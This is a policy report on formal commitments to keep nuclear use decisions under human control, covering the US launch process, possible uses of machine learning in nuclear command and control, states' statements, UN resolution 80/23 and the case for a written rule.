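# Reserving Nuclear Use Decisions for Humans: Formal Commitments and the Reliability of Machine Learning

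## How a nuclear use decision is made and where machine learning could enter it

A human-only rule for nuclear weapons is a formal commitment that only a human may authorise their use, as distinct from owning, deploying or threatening with them. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have all spoken in favour of human control over these weapons. So have India and Pakistan, according to *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Many countries' armed forces are adopting machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from examples. Governments and researchers disagree over whether to write the commitment into policy documents, law or international agreements, and over how much it achieves if software has already shaped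 what the decision-maker sees. Much of that disagreement depends on how a decision to use nuclear weapons is made, and the American procedure is the best documented.

### Authority and the equipment behind it

Nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear forces through an established chain of command. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) makes that authority effective. It includes sensors, computers, communications links and command posts, as well as procedures and the people who run the system. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, calls command and control the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). By some estimates, the American NC3 architecture has about 250 separate systems.

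All of them must meet a standard that *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls “always/never”. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without such an order. These demands conflict, since a lock that makes an unauthorised launch harder can also slow an ordered one.

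Human control over the authorisation of nuclear use in the United States means control by one person, the president, who may take advice or ignore it. Only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, a power that American officials call sole authority. In *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle recounts that the National Security Council adopted the principle in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Neither Congress nor the military has to agree to the order, and neither can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). General Mark Milley, then the president's principal military adviser, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the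 Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

### From detection to launch

Officials do much of the work years before any crisis. Each president keeps or replaces written guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this guidance into more specific instructions, military planners choose targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers review the results. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, keeps the plans current. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, for example, planners take them off the list. The resulting ready-made strike options are in a "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase called the nuclear football.

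A Russian missile attack on the United States would leave the least time to decide. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked through this case step by step in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), counting time from the moment the Russian missiles lift off.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot rocket plumes and alert the early warning teams |
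| 4 | The teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and makes a recommendation |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack and update the predicted targets |
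| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves their identity to the Pentagon's command centre |
| 18–20 | The command centre formats and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order; land-based missile crews also target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
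| 35–40 | US submarines begin launching |

The report at minute 4 is a human judgement about machine data. Ground stations process the satellite signal and pass it to STRATCOM, the Pentagon and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officers would normally bring in increasingly senior people until the president joined. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably go to the president at once. Blair wrote that advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in real events as well as exercises, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

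When the president wants to discuss strike options, the emergency conference becomes a formal decision conference. The president can pick a plan from the black book, do nothing, or ask STRATCOM for a new plan, although a large new plan would take longer than such a crisis allows. A plastic card called the "biscuit" carries a code that proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The launch order, an encrypted message of about 150 characters, contains the unlocking codes, the chosen plan and the launch time.

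Crews check this message against codes in their safes. Each squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people. Neither kind of missile can be recalled after launch. The crews do not know why the president gave the order, so they can confirm that it is authentic but have almost no basis for judging whether it is lawful.

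### Two kinds of sensor

The American warning system checks an apparent attack against two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, a practice called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars bounce radio waves off the missile, so a fault that causes an error in one should not affect the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes a dedicated system that combines such data into the assessment for the president and military leaders.

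In Blair's sequence, the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, after the president's first briefing, so their confirmation arrives during the time set aside for deliberation. Knight-Boyle points out that a president might even order a launch before the radars report. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told her that one can have very high confidence in a warning but almost never certainty. A second sensor also does not protect against a mistake made later, when people or software merge both data streams into a single assessment.

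### Launch under attack

How long the president has to decide depends on what one counts. Blair's sequence allows about seven minutes after the first briefing. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put the figure below ten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, allows two to three minutes at best, after officers have established that the attack is real. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis take a missile flight of about thirty minutes and subtract the launch procedure, which takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. That leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for the command system and the president together. Missiles from submarines near the American coast might take half as long to arrive. All these figures are unmeasured estimates for particular scenarios.

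The deadline comes from an option called launch under attack, which means firing American land-based missiles after an enemy has launched but before its warheads destroy their targets. Silos cannot move, so a president who waits may lose the missiles inside them. But Erin Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy lets the president "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that remain. Submarines might well survive, and bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis.

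William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and the policy analyst Tom Collina argue that the system pushes presidents towards launching. Defenders of the option to launch reply that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Both sides have a point, because the president doesn't have to launch, but waiting seems risky when the option expires within minutes.

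A decision may also begin without any warning of attack. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and Kehler thinks a president would most likely raise the subject of using them during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed adversary. Leaders might then have days or weeks to decide, and they would depend less on missile-warning satellites and more on intelligence about the other side's forces and intentions.

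Less is public about the other nuclear-armed states. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. China's official policy is no first use. India and Pakistan each assign nuclear decisions to a standing body, the Nuclear Command Authority in India and the National Command Authority in Pakistan. A missile fired from one country to the other would arrive in far less than thirty minutes.

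### Written rules and learned models

Computers have been part of nuclear warning since the 1950s, when an American network called SAGE linked early warning systems to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. This older kind of automation follows rules written by engineers. A rule might, for example, raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness for a certain number of seconds and moves as a missile would. Anyone with access can read the rule, argue about the threshold and trace an alert back to the condition that triggered it.

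A machine learning model learns from data instead of following conditions that a programmer wrote. In the most common form, engineers collect many examples labeled with the right answers, such as sensor recordings marked “missile” or “not a missile”, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its answers match the labels. The finished model can pick up patterns too subtle for anyone to spell out, but people can't simply read the reasons for its answers from those numbers. Good test results are also a poor guide to how the model will perform when the data in use differ from the training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are machine learning models that learn from text and produce text in reply.

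Machine learning is hard to apply to early warning because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Dumbacher says that producing good training data for such a model is a notable challenge. She also cautions against assuming that every upgrade involves machine learning. Most of the current American modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital, and the likely exceptions are planning systems, the merging of intelligence data, and early warning.

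### Machine learning along the chain

There is little public evidence of machine learning inside NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, give one current example, the cybersecurity of NC3 systems, which protects the chain but makes none of its judgements. They add that nuclear operations are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov describes a US Space Force framework whose examples of purpose-built AI include systems that help missile warning operators identify the threats they are tracking. Such a tool would be used close to the confidence report at minute 4 or the radar confirmation after it, but an example in a framework is weak evidence that operators on watch depend on one.

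Stated intentions go further. General Anthony Cotton, when he led STRATCOM, said that it would use AI “to enable and accelerate human decision-making” and keep a human in the loop. Richard Correll, who now leads the command, has discussed AI's role in future conflict in general. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he has argued the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning, command and control, and other tasks will have a profound and possibly existential advantage.

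Shanahan, by contrast, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's plans, a version of which Shanahan quotes in the same article, unless decision support does not count as part of the formal procedure. The later report of cybersecurity work also weakens the claim about NC3 systems.

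Shanahan worries more about AI in the systems adjacent to nuclear command. Intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons networks all supply information to nuclear decision-makers, and he warns that leaders may not know that a model has shaped what they see. According to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran.

Other uses remain proposals. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, suggested that models could detect an attack sooner, merge intelligence faster and recommend options, for instance by removing targets that other weapons had already destroyed. On Blair's timeline, those tasks fall mostly within the first ten minutes. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, wanted AI throughout NC3 but insisted that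 a human make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. He expected machines to make many decisions after that first use, possibly including decisions on further nuclear use.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's role come from the debate over autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association quotes a definition that the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, under which a human is in the loop when a weapon system requires “human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets”. A human on the loop supervises a system that can choose and attack targets without approval, and can intervene to stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the system is fully automated.

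For nuclear weapons, a human is in the loop if a machine recommends a strike and then waits for the president to decide. The human is on the loop if the machine would launch at a set time unless the president cancelled, and out of the loop if nobody could stop an automated launch. But the 2012 wording covers a weapon and its targets, not the sensors and assessments that inform the decision. A president could act on a model's confidence level, choose from options ranked by a model, and still count as a human in the loop.

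## What nuclear-armed states have promised, and in what words

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised or endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from the other two, Israel and North Korea. Some of the seven have extended the promise to the sensing and briefing before a decision and the launch procedure after it. Others have promised human control only over the decision itself, or over weapons in general. As a result, one state's wording could permit a machine that another's would rule out.

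### The Western formula

The British government made the earliest of these commitments in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, promising “human political control” of its nuclear weapons “at all times” and “regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems”. This wording allows AI in those systems as long as political leaders keep control of the weapons. The government also encouraged other nuclear-armed states to make similar promises.

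Two months later the United States, the United Kingdom and France went further in a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a periodic meeting of the treaty's members. They committed to “maintain human control and involvement” in “all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment”. This wording covers early warning and the president's briefing, which inform the decision, and the transmission of the order and the launch, which execute it.

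The Biden administration used nearly the same wording in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. It promised that a human would stay “in the loop” in “all actions critical to informing and executing” presidential decisions to “initiate and terminate” nuclear use. The reference to the president reflects the American rule of sole authority. The promise covers ending a nuclear exchange as well as starting one. The British, French, Chinese, Russian, Indian and Pakistani statements do not mention termination.

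The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt this wording. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding practices for armed forces. One practice was for states to keep human control and involvement in the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The revised text of November 2023 omitted it. Dozens of other countries endorsed that version, so their endorsements include no promise about nuclear decisions.

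### From Seoul to the Biden–Xi statement

American officials also pressed China and Russia to commit to human control. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States had made a “clear and strong commitment” to it, as had France and Britain. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reports that he would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia and thought it would be especially welcome among the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises.

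Governments used the “informing and executing” formula again in September 2024 at a summit in Seoul, the second in a series on responsible military AI known as REAIM. About 60 of the 100 governments present adopted a non-binding Blueprint for Action, but China did not, GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) reported. The endorsing governments called it “especially crucial” to keep human control and involvement in the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. Pakistan endorsed the text. The United States, the United Kingdom and France were the only P5 members to do so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025).

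On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed “the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons”. Their statement did not cover the information that goes into the decision or the steps that carry it out, so it was narrower than the promise China had declined to endorse in Seoul two months earlier. The narrower scope may have made agreement easier, although neither government has said so. The commitment was new for China but added little for the United States, whose broader 2022 policy was still in place.

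### American law and policy since 2024

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it US policy that the use of AI “should not compromise” a “principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President” on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a launch key, so failing to object would not count. The section is milder than a 2023 bill against autonomous nuclear launches, which Congress did not pass.

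Section 1638 applies once the president has decided. It protects the steps that officers and crews take to carry out that decision, but Congress did not adopt the word “informing”, which the Biden administration had used two years earlier. A later administration could therefore withdraw the promise about warning and advice without contradicting this part of the law. The section also says “should not”, which expresses a policy rather than a prohibition.

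The broader promise appeared in the 2022 posture review. Every administration from Bill Clinton's to Biden's had produced one, but in March 2026 the Pentagon decided not to write a new one. The Trump administration restated the policy in May 2026, in its national report to that year's NPT review conference, where it promised to keep a human “in the loop” in all cases when “informing and executing the President's decisions” to start or end nuclear use.

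In the new sentence, the administration added “in all cases” and dropped “all actions critical to”. Removing “critical” could extend the promise to even minor steps that inform the president, but without “all actions” it no longer clearly requires a person at each step. The Arms Control Association treats the sentence as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, which is the more natural reading because the administration announced no change.

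### China, Russia, India and Pakistan

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's government wrote that human beings must “take the ultimate responsibility” and that “all relevant weapons systems” must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. This sentence covers more kinds of weapon than the Biden–Xi statement but is less specific, because it does not mention nuclear weapons or define which systems are relevant. Human responsibility alone also does not guarantee that a human made the decision, since a person can bear responsibility for an action that a machine carried out.

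Russia has mostly acted on its own. In comments on a December 2024 General Assembly resolution about military AI in general, it described human control over weapons and equipment that use AI as “an important constraint”. It also said that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force, but objected to several terms that international law does not clearly define, including “meaningful human control”.

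Russia was more specific in its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, stating that people have “a decisive role” in its nuclear affairs and that its top political and military leaders keep those affairs under strict oversight. (Both Russian quotations come from unofficial machine translations.) People's role could be decisive without being exclusive, and this wording doesn't make clear how Russia would apply it to a system like Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system.

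India has made two short statements. In November 2025 its delegate told a UN committee that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). In February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that “decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control”. Misri's wording might also cover decisions to move nuclear forces or put them on alert, since it refers to decisions “regarding” nuclear weapons and not only to decisions to use them.

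In its comments on the December 2024 resolution, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to “meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions”. It supported this principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but did not describe its own procedures in that passage. Pakistan's endorsement of the Seoul text goes further, because that text also covers informing and executing these decisions.

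### The statements side by side

| State | Document | Key words | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | “human political control” | The weapons, at all times |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | NPT working paper, August 2022 | “informing and executing” | Critical steps before and after the decision |
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | “initiate and terminate” | The same steps, for starting and ending nuclear use |
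| About 60 governments, including Pakistan | Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | “especially crucial” | The same steps as in the working paper |
| United States, China | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | “the decision to use” | The decision |
| United States | Section 1638, December 2024 | “positive human actions in execution” | Steps after the president's decision |
| Russia | Comments on the December 2024 UN resolution | “an important constraint” | Weapons and equipment that use AI |
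| Pakistan | Comments on the same resolution | “meaningful human control” | Decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | “ultimate responsibility” | “Relevant” weapons systems |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | “decisions regarding nuclear weapons” | Decisions, not only on use |
| United States | NPT report, May 2026 | “in all cases” | Informing and executing the president's decisions |
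| Russia | NPT report, 2026 | “a decisive role” | The nuclear field as a whole |

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended the wording “only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons”. None of these governments adopted those exact words, though India's statement of November 2025 comes closest.

### Testing the phrases on examples

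The wording of these commitments determines which systems they allow. Suppose a model reads satellite data and sends the president a confidence level for an apparent attack, with no officer reviewing it first. The US–UK–French wording would rule this out, because the report is critical to informing a decision. The Biden–Xi wording would allow it as long as the president still made the choice. Section 1638 would also allow it, because no one has yet given an order to execute.

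If the president chose an option and software did everything else, from transmitting the order to firing the missiles, the arrangement would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording because a human would have made the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would violate both the US–UK–French formula and Section 1638 because no officer or crew member would act after the president.

A machine that launched nuclear weapons without any human decision would break the Biden–Xi statement, India's promises and the American policy of 2022 and 2026. It would surely violate the spirit of Section 1638 too, but the wording is less clear. Congress required human action in carrying out the president's decisions, and in this case there would be no presidential decision to carry out.

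The broadest formula also leaves a gap, because governments can disagree about what counts as "critical". For example, a filter might discard reflections of sunlight before an analyst looks at the satellite data. If it wrongly discarded a real missile launch, or let through a reflection that looked like one, it would change what the president heard. One government might call the filter critical and another might call it routine processing. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that there were no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations.

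### General Assembly resolution 80/23

States without nuclear weapons have asked for more. Mexico began consultations on a UN resolution in July 2025 and presented it on 30 October to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The other initial sponsors of the draft, L.56, were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico's delegate told the committee that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process, according to the transcript in United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3.

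The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the first paragraph after the preamble, the Assembly demanded “human control and oversight” of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. This covers every part of those systems, whether or not it is critical to a decision. However, “oversight” is looser than “in the loop”, because a person who is only “on the loop” still exercises oversight. The resolution does not define “control” or “oversight”.

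In the second paragraph, the Assembly urged nuclear-armed states that had not already done so to publish policies “explicitly affirming and operationalizing” human control. The policies should also guarantee that NC3 systems with AI “will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons”. To operationalise the promise, a government would have to turn it into working procedures, and none of the statements above describes any. The Assembly also asked these states to inform relevant international forums of their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

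It then called for common understandings and confidence-building measures and put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. Although the resolution's first verb is “demands”, it isn't legally binding.

The Assembly explained in the preamble that it feared AI could reduce human control, distort the information available to decision-makers and shorten the time for a response. It also listed technical faults such as malfunction, intrusion and hallucination (plausible but false output). The Assembly took note of the Biden–Xi statement and of the French and British commitment on informing and executing, presenting the resolution as building on promises that nuclear-armed states had already made.

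### Why nuclear-armed states did not vote for it

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, name the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The additional opponent was the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

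Speaking also for the United States and the United Kingdom, France objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did “not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits” of AI. The three states did not object to human control, and in the next sentence they repeated their commitment to it in informing and executing nuclear decisions.

Their complaint has some basis, because the preamble mentions benefits mainly in verifying nuclear disarmament and making it more transparent. It doesn't discuss whether AI could make warning more accurate or give leaders better information. Still, this is a weak reason to oppose a demand that the three governments say they already meet. The explanation doesn't mention the paragraph on turning the promise into working procedures or the request to report on them, although these would have added the most to the governments' existing commitments.

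In the same session, the United States made a separate objection to another resolution, L.46, which deals with military AI in general. It said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" for AI and an attempt to control the technology centrally. The Assembly adopted L.46 by 167 votes to 5, and France and the United Kingdom did not join the United States in opposing it.

Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to discuss AI in NC3 before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Dean had also wanted the P5 to take up the subject. But in early 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that a long-running P5 dialogue on nuclear risk, for experts and young scholars, did not cover AI. By July 2026,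 according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states were holding no active discussions on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. Russia's objection is weaker because the talks it preferred were not under way.

RSIS reports that China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, but gives no details. Pakistan thought the text overlooked risks outside NC3, as well as differences in how states manage their nuclear systems and what they disclose about them. Pakistan's first objection matches Shanahan's concern about AI in the systems around nuclear command.

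India told the committee that AI in NC3 was a complex subject and that states did not yet share an understanding of its concepts. It believed that AI could improve these systems and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American protection, also abstained and called for a better balance between risks and opportunities.

Even some supporters had reservations. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had made the draft much less ambitious during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected it anyway. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought it did not address the particular difficulties of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Switzerland also abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical faults, because malfunction and intrusion can affect any digital system, not only AI.

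Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution because even a non-binding text can create expectations about their conduct. This is an inference from the votes, and no government gave it as a reason. But it fits the pattern that these states have been willing to state the principle in their own words, yet have resisted a text in which others ask them to explain how they apply it.

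### Late 2026

The other diplomatic efforts of 2026 produced little new wording on nuclear weapons. In February the United States and China declined to join the declaration of the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The United States had endorsed the text of the previous summit, in Seoul. Its nuclear promise did not depend on the summits, and it restated that promise three months later in its NPT report. In April the Observer Research Foundation judged in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) that rivalry between states and uneven commitments still limited what resolution 80/23 could achieve.

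Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement (“US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...”, November 2026). China's account referred to keeping AI “always under human control”, according to Catherine Thorbecke's “The AI arms race has a new front” (December 2026).

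Bessent's version would apply to far more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than the "human control" of the 2024 statement, because a person can be involved in a decision without having the final word. Neither government can easily hold the other to the understanding without an agreed text. The Biden–Xi sentence remains the clearest wording on nuclear use that the two countries share.

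On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a “Manchester Compact” on subjects including human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, “We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI”). The proposal concerns AI in general, and Britain's specific nuclear commitments remain those of 2022.

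States that reject nuclear weapons made their own appeal a few days later. At a forum in New York on 29 November, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that the speed of AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis, though he accepted that AI might help them identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

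The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has 75 member countries, followed that week. On 4 December the members called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They warned about AI in command, control and communications, and also in early-warning systems, which supply information used in a decision. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story published by WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

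## The case for a written rule that only humans may authorise use

Seven nuclear-armed states have already endorsed some form of human control, so people who argue for a human-only rule mostly want governments to make an existing promise firmer and more exact. In 2021, for example, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised the United States to “clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy” that only human beings can authorise nuclear employment, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp have also favoured such commitments. Members of Congress quoted the commission's advice in the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, a bill that would have barred funding for nuclear launches outside human control.

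The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the newest proposal, *Advancing human control of military AI*, in September 2026. In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of China's Fudan University set out steps that the United States and China could take. Jiang proposed explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered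 the action.

### How a rule could change behaviour

The argument starts with time pressure. A president facing a missile attack might have about seven minutes to deliberate, so software that saves even one minute is attractive. FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), which records a meeting on the subject, lists more decision time among the key objectives attendees discussed. The attendees knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command, control and communications.

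Without such guidance, a series of small and reasonable upgrades could gradually reduce the human role. A model might first sort sensor data, then rank strike options, then prepare a recommended order for an officer to approve. If officers approved the recommendation in every exercise, a later planner might come to see their approval as a delay. Nobody would have proposed letting a machine start a nuclear war. In his reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao writes that in many systems that nominally have a human in or on the loop, the person gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

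AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives a reason to doubt that a machine would ever get launch authority. Elected leaders who proposed it would face a public outcry and probably lose their jobs. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI “almost all of the time”. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up consequential decisions, and China's command structure reserves authority over nuclear weapons for its top leader. These are good reasons to think no leader will openly hand over the decision, but they are less reassuring about a gradual drift towards machine control, which could happen without any leader proposing it.

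A public rule would make officials more accountable for drift. Someone who wanted to remove a human approval step would have to argue that the rule allowed it or request an exception under their own name. Military lawyers and members of Congress could check the design against the rule, and an engineer with doubts could cite it to a superior. The rule would work best against a clear violation, such as removing the last human approval. It would help much less against the earlier upgrades, which leave the final decision with a person.

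The rule would also make a person responsible for the decision. The 2021 commission (NSCAI) wrote in chapter 4 of its report that a human “can and should be held accountable” for the development, testing, use and behaviour of any autonomous weapon. For American nuclear weapons that person is the president, whom Congress can impeach and voters can remove. The sponsors of the 2023 bill added that the laws of war require a human to judge whether an attack is lawful. Holding a person responsible for a machine's decision would satisfy neither argument.

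Supporters also hope a written rule would reassure rivals. If Chinese leaders suspect that an American machine could order a strike the moment it detects an opening, they might shorten their own procedures or automate part of their response, which could lead American planners to do the same. If each side credibly promised to keep humans in control, both would have less reason to take these steps. This is the least tested part of the case, because outsiders can't observe what a rival would have built without such promises.

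Finally, supporters say that governments that already follow the rule would lose little by writing it down. The commission called human authorisation existing policy, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their own version even while voting against a UN resolution on the subject. Governments would still lose some flexibility, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that states like to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology. But this is also a reason to act early, since a government can give up a system more easily before a command has built its plans around it.

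Supporters see the rule as a kind of insurance, in which a small restriction today guards against a decision that a future government might make under pressure. Critics may object that a rule that requires no change now has no effect, which would be true if governments were certain to keep their current practice. Perry World House adds that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply for years while the relevant systems were still changing.

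### The forms a rule can take

The commission wanted a public affirmation, the sponsors of the 2023 bill wanted a ban on spending, and Jiang wants red lines that two governments share. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, goes further and calls for a formal commitment, ideally a binding agreement. These proposals differ in whom they would bind and how easily a government could escape them.

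| Form | Example | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture document | US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The executive branch, as policy | The president or a successor, without a vote | Criticism, or correction from within the government |
| Statement of policy in a statute | Section 1638, 2024 | The executive branch, as Congress's stated policy | Congress, by passing another law | Hearings and questions, but no set penalty |
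| Ban on funding | The 2023 bill, which did not pass | Officials who spend federal money | Congress, by passing another law | Investigation, discipline or prosecution |
| Ban on the conduct itself | Senate committee draft, 2026 | The armed forces | Congress, by passing another law | Investigation, and whatever penalty other laws provide |
| Joint statement | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Both governments, politically | Either government, at any time | Protest and loss of trust |
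| Treaty | None on this subject | Its parties, under international law | A party that withdraws under its terms | Formal complaint, countermeasures or withdrawal by others |

The posture document is the weakest form of the rule at home and the quickest to write. According to ChinaTalk's interview with former officials, think tanks and academics had discussed AI for several years before officials added the 2022 sentence to a paragraph about unintended escalation, alongside other controls against accidental use. Officials were able to add the sentence without a vote in Congress or a foreign partner, and their successors were able to skip the review in 2026 without either.

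A statute protects better against a change of president than a policy commitment does, because repealing it takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. RSIS's *AI NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* attributes much of the shift in American policy on AI and nuclear weapons since January 2025 to the change of administration. The promise of human control survived only because the Trump administration chose to restate it.

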